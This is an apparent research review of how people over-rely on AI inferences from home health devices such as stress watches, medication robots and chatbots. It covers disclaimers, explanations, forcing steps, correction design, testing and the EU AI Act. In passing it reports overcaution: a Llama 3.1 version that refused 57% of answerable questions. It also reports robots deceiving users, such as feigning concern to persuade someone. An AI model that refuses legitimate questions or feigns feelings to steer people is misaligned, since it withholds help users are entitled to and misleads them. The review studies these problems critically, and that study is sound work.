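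Other results are null or mixed. In Todkar's survey, a disclaimer's position and boldness made no significant difference to its reported influence. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, between 50% and 89% of people, depending on the case, would have sought a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, and the range was similar without one. The 89% figure came from a case where the advice claimed that heartburn is never dangerous. Since 77% of participants had judged that claim inaccurate, the bad advice may have prompted their caution more than the disclaimer did.

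A disclaimer can make a system seem more credible. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, most participants took a voice assistant's disclaimer as a reminder to be careful, but some thought it made the assistant seem more professional. One of them said that "real companies always have a disclaimer". One of Todkar's respondents also became more confident in an AI that seemed to know its limits.

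### Reasons that persuade and records to check

Designers often add an explanation so that people can judge an inference for themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. In the experiment, 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot.

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
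|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement in the first row is higher for wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that mislead most people. Explanations raised agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

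Participants rated the chatbot's justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The researchers obtained the justifications for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. If a system can produce equally good justifications for right and wrong answers, its justification is not evidence that its answer is right.

Explanations are therefore most likely to increase over-reliance when they read well and the reader doesn't know enough to find the flaw. They also discourage questions. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no sources, the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans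 live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

Sources help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who didn't.

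In a home, the most useful source for a system to cite is often the history of its data. Suppose a device reminds a man to take a pill at 4 PM, but he remembers the time as 5 PM. "Taking your medicine at a regular time helps it work" sounds equally convincing whether the schedule is right or wrong. If the device instead says "Anna changed this from 5 PM to 4 PM on Tuesday", he can call Anna to check. Similarly, a note that someone started wearing a new watch on Monday could explain a sudden change in their resting heart rate.

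There is little direct evidence for this kind of record. The medication robot's detailed explanation made people suspect the user's memory less and an edited schedule more, but it made no clear difference to whether they followed the robot. The record might work better with a button to call Anna, or beside a photograph of the prescription label. If the man's memory is failing, the record may be more useful to his daughter than to him.

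### Naming the feeling or describing the signal

A system can tell a wearer "Your heart rate was higher than usual while you sat still" instead of "You are stressed." The first statement describes the body rather than a feeling, so it remains true if the cause was excitement or coffee. The wearer can check it roughly by taking their pulse. It doesn't contradict someone who feels calm, so they have no reason to revise their own report. Dritsa and Houben argue that it may be wrong to call a mismatch between felt stress and sensor data an inaccuracy, because the two don't correspond exactly.

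In the skin-conductance experiment, the words "stressed" and "engaged" shifted people's feelings in different directions, which supports letting users label their own state. But many people want an interpretation, and some need one. Dritsa and Houben report that users often don't understand what their measurements mean. An anxious person who is told only that their heart rate is raised may think of heart disease, which is worse than a wrong stress label. People who struggle to recognise their own emotions would get little help from a description of their pulse.

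Leaving out the label doesn't reliably prevent overtrust either. Dritsa and Houben cite Moodlight, an installation whose light changed colour with people's bodily arousal, as a system that people overtrusted to understand their feelings. Describing the signal also requires inferences, since the software has to work out what is "usual" and whether the person was sitting still, but these are smaller claims and easier to check.

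A reasonable compromise is for the system to describe the signal and list several possible causes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a system explains the alternatives when its confidence is low and only its leading conclusion when it is high.

How much a system interprets its readings should also depend on who or what can check the inference. Only the wearer can say whether they felt stressed, so a watch adds little by telling them they were. Naming a possible irregular heartbeat is more useful, because an electrocardiogram can confirm it, and a wearer told only about uneven gaps between beats might not know to get one.

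### Declining to give a score

A system should decline to score someone when it has too little usable signal or when repeated calculations give conflicting results. It should also decline when the person differs from those it was tested on, for example because they take medicine that slows the heart.

Declining to make an inference means missing some true warnings. The earlier hypothetical watch gave 40 true alerts and 95 false ones in 1,000 readings. Suppose its designers withhold alerts based on the noisiest readings, which produced 12 of the true alerts and 57 of the false ones. Of the 66 alerts that remain, 28 are right, so the share of correct alerts rises from 30% to 42%. But the watch now misses 22 of the 50 stressful readings instead of 10.

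That is probably a good trade for stress, but it could be a terrible one for an irregular heartbeat. A system that can't reach a conclusion about something dangerous should still recommend a test or urgent care. It should also tell the wearer that it couldn't reach a conclusion, because they may take silence as a sign that all is well.

Users may not welcome this caution. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a chatbot's answers over 18 exchanges. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. When a chatbot refused some questions, people judged its other answers no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused.

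The study measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether refusals protect people from acting on errors. But its results explain why a company that tunes its product to user ratings might prefer to display a doubtful score. A system can also be too cautious. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

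### One stress alert, rewritten

The table applies the changes to one alert. The "3 in 10" comes from the hypothetical watch, and a real product would need a figure from its own testing.

| Change | Message | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | "You are stressed." | |
| Uncertainty | "You may be stressed. About 3 in 10 alerts like this match how wearers feel." | A reason for the wearer to give their own feeling more weight |
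| Data history | "You may be stressed. About 3 in 10 alerts like this match how wearers feel. Based on your pulse from 2:05 to 2:20, with 13 minutes of clear signal." | A time to think back to, and a way to spot a poor reading |
| Signal wording | "Your heart rate was 15 beats above your usual from 2:05 to 2:20 while you sat still, with 13 minutes of clear signal. Stress, excitement, coffee or a developing illness can cause this. About 3 in 10 wearers report stress at such times." | A statement that can be true even if the wearer felt calm |
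| Abstention, if the signal is poor | "No reading from 2:05 to 2:20 because the strap was loose. This doesn't mean you were calm." | No score from bad data, and no false reassurance |

The fourth message is the most informative but is far too long for a watch face. Designers would have to show one line and put the rest behind a tap. Most participants in the experiment with sources never opened a link, so the first line has to be safe to read alone. "Heart rate up while sitting, cause unclear" would be safer than "You are stressed" with the doubts on the next screen.

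## Safeguards in how the exchange is arranged

Someone whose watch shows the cautious message "Heart rate up while sitting, cause unclear" may still conclude that they are stressed, because they read the message before considering how they felt. Besides changing the wording, designers can ask wearers how they feel before showing the message, slow the exchange down, make it easy to disagree, or add an outside check. Each of these takes effort, and some of the people who most need protection have little energy for it.

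### Asking before telling

For a morning sleep score, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The software calculates the score and stores it before the wearer sees anything.
2. The wearer rates how rested they feel, with "not sure" as one of the answers.
3. The software saves that answer and never overwrites it.
4. The wearer sees the score beside their own answer.

Storing the score first matters most with chatbots, which might otherwise fit the inference to whatever the user has just said.

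Many tracker users do this in reverse. One exerciser whom Ibrahim and colleagues interviewed looked at a readiness score of 80 and then considered whether they felt like an 80, by which point the score may already have influenced their answer.

Asking first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think when deciding. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

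| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made another mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the meals, the two AI groups were about equally accurate (57% with a forcing step and 56% without). Since the AI was right three times out of four, these averages imply that when it was right, about 67% of answers were correct with a forcing step and about 72% without. So the steps may also have made people reject some good advice. The three steps did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking first over a simple delay.

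Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but chance could explain both differences. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger effect. Trainee teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a plan and a reason for it, with AI advice that was misleading in half of the scenarios. Those who answered before seeing the advice copied misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% of those who saw it first. With good advice the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 65.2% and 66.2%, but the study's margin of error allows for a loss of about 12 percentage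 points in accuracy from answering first.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that the benefit of judging before seeing an AI's assessment can disappear when people can revise their answer afterwards. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged before seeing it, 66% were right. After they saw the wrong assessment and could change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start. Few of them adopted the AI's verdict outright. Most of those who answered wrongly rated the likelihood of guilt "medium".

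Other results are also mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022) cites one experiment in which a provisional answer slightly improved accuracy and another that detected no anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first figure they see.

Unlike a court, designers can let a person's first answer about how they feel stand as the record, even if the person changes their mind after seeing the score. If a wearer later decides that they slept badly, a relative, a doctor or the developer can see that the feeling came after the score. On present evidence, this is a stronger reason to ask first than any effect that asking first has on what people believe.

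People can manage a few questions a day, as the students in the Garmin study did, but nobody could answer one before every three-minute reading.

### When the system then agrees

When a person has already committed to an answer, an AI inference that agrees with it can give false confirmation. In the design described in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants decided whether two faces matched, then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. This removes explicit confirmation, but anyone who works out the rule will take the absence of an AI answer as agreement.

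Another approach is "evaluative AI", discussed in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which gives evidence for and against the hypothesis a person is considering and need not recommend an answer. A man who blames his tiredness on overwork would see that his hours had gone up, but also that he had been just as tired on holiday, which counts against his explanation. Weighing this evidence takes him longer than reading a conclusion. According to the same paper, people who see a recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, which helps explain why products usually show one first.

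Relatives can't begin with their own feeling, because the inference is about someone else, so a forcing step has to direct their attention to the evidence. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) explored three such steps with eye doctors: examining the case before seeing the AI's assessment, justifying the decision, and considering the opposite conclusion. The doctors had been spending less time on images the AI marked green, although they knew it assessed only a limited number of symptoms. A daughter who sees "all normal" on her father's monitor may likewise stop looking for problems.

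*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used more pointed questions. Before giving a final assessment of an AI-written draft, some participants had to name an assumption behind the AI's plan, while others had to say what would happen if its most important step failed. If the daughter were asked the first question about a bed sensor's report of a restless night, she might remember that the sensor assumes her father was alone in the bed. If the dog sleeps there too, its movements could explain the report.

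### Responding to unusually high or low trust

Designers could reserve forcing steps for the moments when people are most likely to make mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people with university degrees answer school science questions and doctors diagnose written cases. For each of 30 problems, each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

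Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how often they accepted its wrong diagnoses and rejected its right ones. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer if a person's trust was below 5, and one or two reasons the answer might be wrong if trust was above 8. The table gives the results for science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. The first two rows cover cases where the person had at first disagreed with the model.

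| Trust before the question | Outcome | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In earlier tests with a simulated AI, showing highly trusting people, including doctors, reasons to doubt the advice also reduced over-reliance. Showing those reasons to everyone all the time worked less well, and in one test it left highly trusting people worse off than no intervention. A ten-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing people with low trust a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice did not help.

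None of these tasks concerned the participant's own body. Every question had a correct answer, which participants learned straight away, so they could adjust their trust to how often the AI was right. Someone who reads a daily stress score never gets that feedback. Their reported trust may reflect the brand or the last reading that happened to match their mood, and nobody knows whether it would predict errors as well as trust did in these tasks.

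Telling a trusting wearer that coffee could explain a reading is accurate and does little harm, so this response to high trust probably carries over. Giving doubtful users supporting evidence works badly when the inference is about feelings. If someone rejects a stress score because they feel calm, a paragraph arguing that they are stressed presses them to disregard their own sense of calm, which is the best evidence available. Supporting evidence makes sense when a user doubts an inference about an irregular heartbeat or a missed dose, because something outside the person can settle the question.

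A product would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, and the estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. Asking users directly is more reliable but adds a question. Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust, because a seller could use the same information to manipulate them.

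High trust can be justified. If a dispenser's log is right 99% of the time, a warning shown whenever trust exceeds 8 will mostly cast doubt on correct records. The researchers suggest comparing trust with the system's accuracy, which is possible for pill counts but much harder for moods.

### Making correction ordinary

An edit button protects people only if they use it, and the KnowMe participants hesitated to. The way the choice is presented may add to this reluctance. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or modify it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all assessments, including those where officials were right to agree, so it doesn't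 measure over-reliance. Still, it suggests that an option to disagree can go almost unused for years.

In the experiment's version of that screen, confirming took one click, whereas modifying opened a list and required another choice. A home device could avoid that imbalance by following a mood inference with "fits", "doesn't fit" and "not sure" buttons of the same size, each taking one tap. It should ask after inferences that are likely to be right as well as doubtful ones, so that the question doesn't seem like a sign of trouble. It is also easier to disagree when the screen asks "Does this fit how you felt?" than when it offers "Report an error", which requires a person to say the device malfunctioned.

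How the system responds to a correction should depend on what is being corrected. If a woman marks "low mood" as wrong, the screen should show her answer and stop repeating the inference for that day. If she marks "missed dose" as wrong, her correction may need checking, since her memory can fail too. In both cases the system should keep the original inference, her first report and the correction as separate entries. It should also send the correction to everyone who received the inference, so that her daughter, for example, doesn't go on believing something she has denied.

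Developers who learn from users' corrections have to be careful not to treat silence as agreement. Suppose a monitor makes 100 inferences, 30 of them wrong, and its user corrects ten of the errors. A developer who counts the other 90 inferences as correct will estimate an error rate of 10% and add 20 wrong labels to the training data. Developers would get a better estimate by asking users about their state at randomly chosen moments, before showing them what the monitor inferred.

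The opposite danger is that a system learns too readily from its user's corrections. A chatbot that drops every conclusion its user dislikes will end up agreeing with them, and a heart monitor's alert may be correct the sixth time even if the user dismissed the first five. Users' corrections about their feelings can change how a device describes those feelings, but they shouldn't switch off a warning that a medical test could confirm.

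### Checks outside the exchange

Some disagreements between a person and the system need evidence that comes from neither of them. A check is useful only if it doesn't depend on whatever may have caused the original error. A second reading taken with the same loose strap may repeat the first error, which counting the pulse by hand would avoid. Similarly, a son who has seen only the monitor's app can't confirm its report that his mother ate, but a neighbour who had lunch with her can.

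Checking every AI inference would exhaust the people involved, so the threshold for checking should depend on how much harm a wrong action would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Inference | Action that may follow | If the inference is wrong | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recovery | Going to bed early | Little harm, easily undone | None |
| Restless night | A carer cancels an outing | The person loses the day out | Ask the person first |
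| Missed dose | Taking another tablet | Possibly serious, can't be undone | Pill count, then a pharmacist or nurse |
| "Nothing urgent" despite severe symptoms | Staying at home | Possibly fatal | Seek care without waiting for a check |

The last row sets a stricter standard for reassurance than for alarm. A person with chest pain should be able to ignore a reassuring answer without first collecting more evidence.

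### A disputed dose

Suppose a robot's log shows that a man hasn't taken his afternoon tablet, and the man is sure that he has. Past records show that he has taken it by this time on 80% of days. When he has taken it, the log misses the dose 10% of the time, and he remembers taking it 95% of the time. When he hasn't, the log is right 95% of the time, but he wrongly believes he took it 40% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent:

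odds that he took it = (0.8 × 0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.40) = 0.076 ÷ 0.076 = 1

The chance that he has taken the tablet is therefore 50%. The log is more reliable than his account, but he usually takes his tablet, and these two facts cancel out. A robot that relied only on its log would be wrong half the time in disputes like this.

What he should do depends on the medicine. With p for the chance that he has already taken it:

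expected harm of taking a tablet now = p × harm of a double dose

expected harm of not taking one = (1 − p) × harm of a missed dose

A conclusive check is worth making if the harm it causes is less than the smaller of these two figures. The units of harm below are invented, and the check causes 2 units.

| | Harm of a double dose | Harm of a missed dose | Expected harm if he takes one | Expected harm if he doesn't | Check? |
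|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Medicine that is dangerous in excess | 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Medicine that is dangerous to miss | 10 | 100 | 5 | 50 | Yes |

If no check is possible in time, leaving the tablet is the better choice for the second medicine, and taking it is better for the third. Neither the robot nor the man should have to work this out on the spot, so a pharmacist or prescriber can write the rule for each medicine in advance and the robot can show it.

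The exchange itself could then go like this:

1. The robot asks whether he has had his afternoon tablet before it mentions the log.
2. When he says yes, it describes the record and not his behaviour: "The dispenser hasn't opened since nine this morning."
3. He holds off taking another tablet while they check, unless the written rule forbids a delay. A few minutes' wait is usually easy to make up for, and a swallowed tablet isn't.
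4. They count the tablets. If a pack of 28 should hold 18 after today's dose and it holds 18, he has probably taken it. If it holds 19, he probably hasn't.
5. If the count doesn't settle it, the robot calls the pharmacist, nurse or relative named in his plan and gives both accounts.
6. The log records how the dispute ended.

A pill count can also be wrong, because a tablet can leave the pack without anyone swallowing it. Some residents in the Honeywell trial opened their pill containers without taking anything, which a lid sensor would have recorded as a dose but a pill count would not. In step 5, a message such as "he remembers taking it, but the dispenser recorded nothing" lets his daughter judge for herself, whereas "Dad missed his tablet" rules out his account. If the same dispute keeps recurring, someone should test the sensor and consider whether his memory is changing, because the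 log alone can't show which is at fault.

### People for whom effort may fail

None of the forcing experiments described above focused on people with dementia. Participants were 37 on average in Buçinca and colleagues' study and in their early thirties in Agudo and colleagues' study. The other experiments included students and doctors. *Night Watch*, a survey of older adults who track their sleep, found that the data's usefulness to them depended on how easily they could interpret it and whether the device gave practical guidance. This suggests what older users want from a tracker, but the survey didn't test a safeguard.

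There are reasons to expect weaker effects. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people fall back on a language model's answer when a task demands more thought than they can give it. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing steps did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, but that result depends on the measure. Only those people improved reliably at getting the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%, against 3% to 6% for the rest). The two groups improved about equally at spotting the right ingredient to remove. A simple question may therefore help people who would not benefit from a complicated one.

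Someone with dementia may answer "Did you take your tablet?" with a guess, and writing the guess down makes it seem more reliable than it is. The question can also feel like a test that they fail every day. Many people who could not answer it can still answer "Does anything hurt now?", because they don't need to remember the morning. So it would be sensible to keep asking people how they feel but stop relying on them to catch errors about what they did.

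Those errors need safeguards that work without the person's effort. A dispenser can refuse to release a second dose too soon, and a carer can count the tablets each evening. But a false record of a dose would make the dispenser withhold a tablet the person needs, so a carer or pharmacist must be able to override the lock, and someone who can do so must be reachable when needed. For people with severe fatigue or pain, designers can cut the number of questions, accept one-tap answers and treat "not now" as a valid reply.

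Each added step can also make users less patient. *Who Does What?* cites work in which cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias, and links this to alert fatigue among physicians. Menon proposes that when a user's willingness to engage with a robot falls below a set threshold, the robot should delay, soften or omit minor prompts, such as offers of a drink, so that the user still responds to a warning about the oven. The same rule could apply to questions, since a user who has had to justify ignoring ten stress scores may not read the next message, even if it is about their heart.

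In an emergency, a safeguard that causes delay can do more harm than the error it prevents. People also seem to need safeguards most when they have no time for them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and time pressure strengthened the AI's influence. A 30-second wait is harmless before showing a sleep score, but indefensible before calling for help after a fall. A fall detector should call for help first and ask the user questions while help is on its way. The extra step should come when someone tries to cancel the call, because a person who has hit their head may insist that they are fine.

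## Safeguards in how the system is presented, tested and regulated

A system's face and voice can affect how much people trust it before it makes any inferences. Designers often make health assistants seem human to win that trust. In *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025) propose making them clearly non-human instead. Their "xenomorphic" (alien-shaped) assistant might have four arms, three eyes, no nose and scaly skin, and speak fluently in a voice nobody would mistake for a person's. It would still have a body, physical or on a screen, because they believe people interact best with embodied beings.

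Their reasons don't include over-reliance. They argue that illness calls for human company, that good relationships with doctors improve patients' health, and that a machine imitating a doctor could weaken those relationships. They also cite the "uncanny valley", the revulsion people feel towards a figure that looks almost human. Finally, they warn that research on which faces people trust could lead designers to build stereotypes about sex, ethnicity and age into an artificial doctor.

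No experiment supports the proposal, and it's unclear whether an alien assistant would reduce over-reliance. The doctor's picture in the diabetes app gives some reason to think it would, but the E-meter convinced people without looking human, and the experiment with two voices detected no difference in what people did. Milford and colleagues hope that patients will form close bonds with alien assistants, as they do with therapy animals. Patients who accept wrong inferences because they are attached to an assistant could become just as attached to an alien one.

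Aroyo and colleagues think the advice to avoid making robots humanlike is too simple. Some people overtrust machines because they believe machines are objective and never fail. A more humanlike robot might seem more fallible to them, but they could also credit it with good intentions it doesn't have.

A less drastic option is to remove only the features that imply something false, such as a white coat, the title "Doctor" or the sentence "I'm worried about you". Patients may welcome this. Healthcare in Europe, a medical news site, describes a University of Surrey study in which many patients found it suspicious when a chatbot invited them to chat "as if I am a real person".

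### The price of being ignored

A robot that people don't trust enough can also put them in danger, because its warning about the oven works only if they act on it. Menon therefore treats social credibility, or how well a robot follows the social norms of the home, as a condition of safety. A robot loses credibility if it interrupts too often, comes too close or fails to respond to the user, who may then ignore it or switch it off. She cites research in which people were more willing to switch off a robot they saw as just a machine than one they saw as intelligent and social. In another study she cites, drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would be useful.

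Similarly, the review *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents* found that human-like qualities were a critical influence on acceptance of health chatbots in 49 of 73 studies of patients. This is evidence about whether people will use a chatbot, not whether they reject its mistakes.

Designers therefore face a trade-off. A more sociable system may persuade people to follow more of its right prompts and more of its wrong ones. It is the better choice when:

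extra right prompts followed × benefit of each > extra wrong prompts followed × harm of each

Suppose people follow 70% of correct prompts and 40% of incorrect ones from a plain robot, but 90% of correct prompts and 70% of incorrect ones from a sociable robot. The table applies these invented rates to 100 oven warnings, 90 of which are correct, and 100 stress alerts, 30 of which are correct.

| | Plain robot | Sociable robot | Difference |
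|---|---|---|---|
| Right oven warnings followed | 63 | 81 | +18 |
| Wrong oven warnings followed | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Right stress alerts followed | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Wrong stress alerts followed | 28 | 49 | +21 |

For warnings about the oven, the sociable robot is better unless a wrong warning does more than six times as much harm as a right one does good. That is unlikely, because a wrong warning only makes the user walk to the kitchen. For alerts about stress, the sociable robot is better only if a right alert does more than 3.5 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. One robot could use a warm, insistent tone for hazards the user can check and a flat tone for inferences about the user's feelings. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would respond to the two tones differently.

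### Testing for over-reliance before release

Accuracy tests alone can't show which of two products will mislead people more often:

accepted errors = number of inferences × error rate × over-reliance rate

A monitor that scores better on an accuracy test can still result in users accepting more errors. If a monitor is wrong 5% of the time and its users accept 80% of its errors, they accept 40 errors in every 1,000 inferences. If another monitor is wrong 10% of the time but its users accept only 30% of its errors, they accept 30.

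Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers compare how often people rely on a system with how often it is right, and record whether they check its answers. For a home health product, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose inferences with a known answer, such as whether a tablet is still in its pack.
2. Recruit the people who will use the product, including older people, people with memory problems, and the relatives and carers who will receive its alerts.
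3. Record what each person believes before they see the inference.
4. Show mostly right inferences with some planted errors, and record what the person does as well as what they say.
5. Calculate over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and compare them with limits set before the test.
6. Repeat the test after several months of use.

When the inference is a score, such as how rested someone is, people may move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

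weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (system's answer − first answer)

Someone who rates their rest at 7 out of 10, then changes their answer to 5 after seeing a score of 3, has moved halfway towards the score and so given it a weight of 0.5. Researchers can show people an invented score and see how much it changes their answers, as in the sleep experiments.

The precision of an over-reliance test depends more on how many wrong inferences participants respond to than on how many inferences they see in total. Estimating an over-reliance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 responses to wrong inferences. If each participant sees 20 inferences and two are wrong, the test needs at least 48 people, and more in practice because one person's two responses will tend to be similar. Each group that might behave differently, such as people with dementia, needs its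 own sample. Adding more errors would reduce the number of participants needed, but they would probably notice and become warier than real customers.

Researchers also have to record what people do, because people's opinions of a system can change while their behaviour stays the same. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and others in which people considered a robot less reliable when it behaved erratically but were no less willing to carry out its odd requests. In an emergency simulation by Robinette and others, people tended to follow a robot instead of the exit signs, even when the robot had already malfunctioned.

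Repeating the test at home raises an ethical problem because a false reminder about a real medicine could cause a double dose. Researchers would have to use vitamin tablets or harmless scores instead, and not tamper with emergency alerts. Participants should also agree in advance to receive some false messages, but this warning may make them more careful, and the test would then underestimate over-reliance among customers. A maker can avoid the deception by waiting for real errors. For example, it could compare a dispenser's log with weekly pill counts and ask what the user did when the two differed. This takes longer, and a person with dementia may need a carer's help to take part.

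### Demonstrations with a hidden operator

The agenda by Aroyo and colleagues came out of a half-day online workshop with 25 participants in 2020, so it contains specialists' views on what needed study and no new measurements. It lists six topics: a shared definition of overtrust, deception, human likeness, the network of companies and institutions around a robot, liability, and public education.

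Many robot experiments deceive participants with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act alone. Researchers often have no alternative when the technology doesn't exist yet. But the operator notices confusion, understands half-finished sentences and avoids obvious mistakes, so participants may think the robot is more capable than it is. Under reporting guidelines, researchers should therefore describe the operator's training, error rate and knowledge of the hypothesis. A pre-release test should use the product's own software, because an operator's planned mistakes may be nothing like those caused by a loose sensor.

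The agenda also distinguishes three forms of deception by the finished product. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, appear to have feelings it lacks, or conceal something it has, such as a camera that keeps recording. Designers can cause any of these through neglect. Aroyo and colleagues don't condemn all deception, and suggest that some can make care more efficient or encourage cooperation. Allowing it is risky for health inferences, because a robot that feigns concern to get a man to take his tablet will be just as persuasive when its log is wrong.

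Liability could give makers a reason to run such tests. Under European product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Aroyo and colleagues point out that makers who advertise safety and trust raise those expectations, and so increase their own legal risk.

### What the rules reach

Neither European nor American rules require the maker of a stress score, care robot or health chatbot to measure an over-reliance rate.

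| Rule | Stress score | Care robot | Health chatbot | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if stress counts as an emotion | Yes, but the strictest duties depend on its purpose | Yes, mainly a duty to disclose that it is AI | Accuracy, for high-risk systems |
| FDA wellness policy | Yes, and exempts most | Only functions limited to wellness | Only functions limited to wellness | Accuracy, for values that resemble clinical ones |
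| FDA decision-software guidance | No, if it makes no medical claim | If it gives medical recommendations | If its intended use is medical | Sometimes usability tests, for professionals' software |
| ISO 13482 | No | Yes, if it isn't a medical device | No | Tests of safety hazards |
| BS 8611 | No | Yes, as voluntary guidance | Only as part of a robot | Recommends validation with users |

### The EU AI Act

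The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a watch's estimate of remaining energy seems to fall outside the definition. A stress score is harder to classify because "stress" can mean either an emotion or a bodily state. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't allow employers to monitor workers' general stress levels under the health and safety exception to the Act's ban on emotion recognition, which suggests the Commission treats stress as an emotion. A maker could argue that its score measures only bodily arousal, but it would then have a reason to stop labelling the score "stress".

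The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that infers low mood from typed words, since the content of a text isn't biometric data, but it probably does cover one that uses the user's tone of voice.

The Act's provisions took effect, or will take effect, at different times:

- **Ban at work and in schools.** Since February 2025, employers and schools have not been allowed to use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a watch that someone wears privately.
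- **Notice to users.** Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. An organisation that uses emotion recognition on people must also tell them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that most of these transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026.
- **High-risk duties.** The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

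Telling users that a system is AI is a weak safeguard against over-reliance. The people who believed the E-meter knew it was an algorithm, and some trusted it for that reason.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This suits a care home where staff watch a monitor, but it works poorly for someone wearing a device alone at home, because the Act assigns oversight to people acting for an organisation that uses the system, and a private wearer has no such organisation. The Act also does not require evidence that awareness of the bias changes what people do. A provider could treat over-reliance as a foreseeable risk and test for it, but the Act does not specify how to measure it or how much is acceptable.

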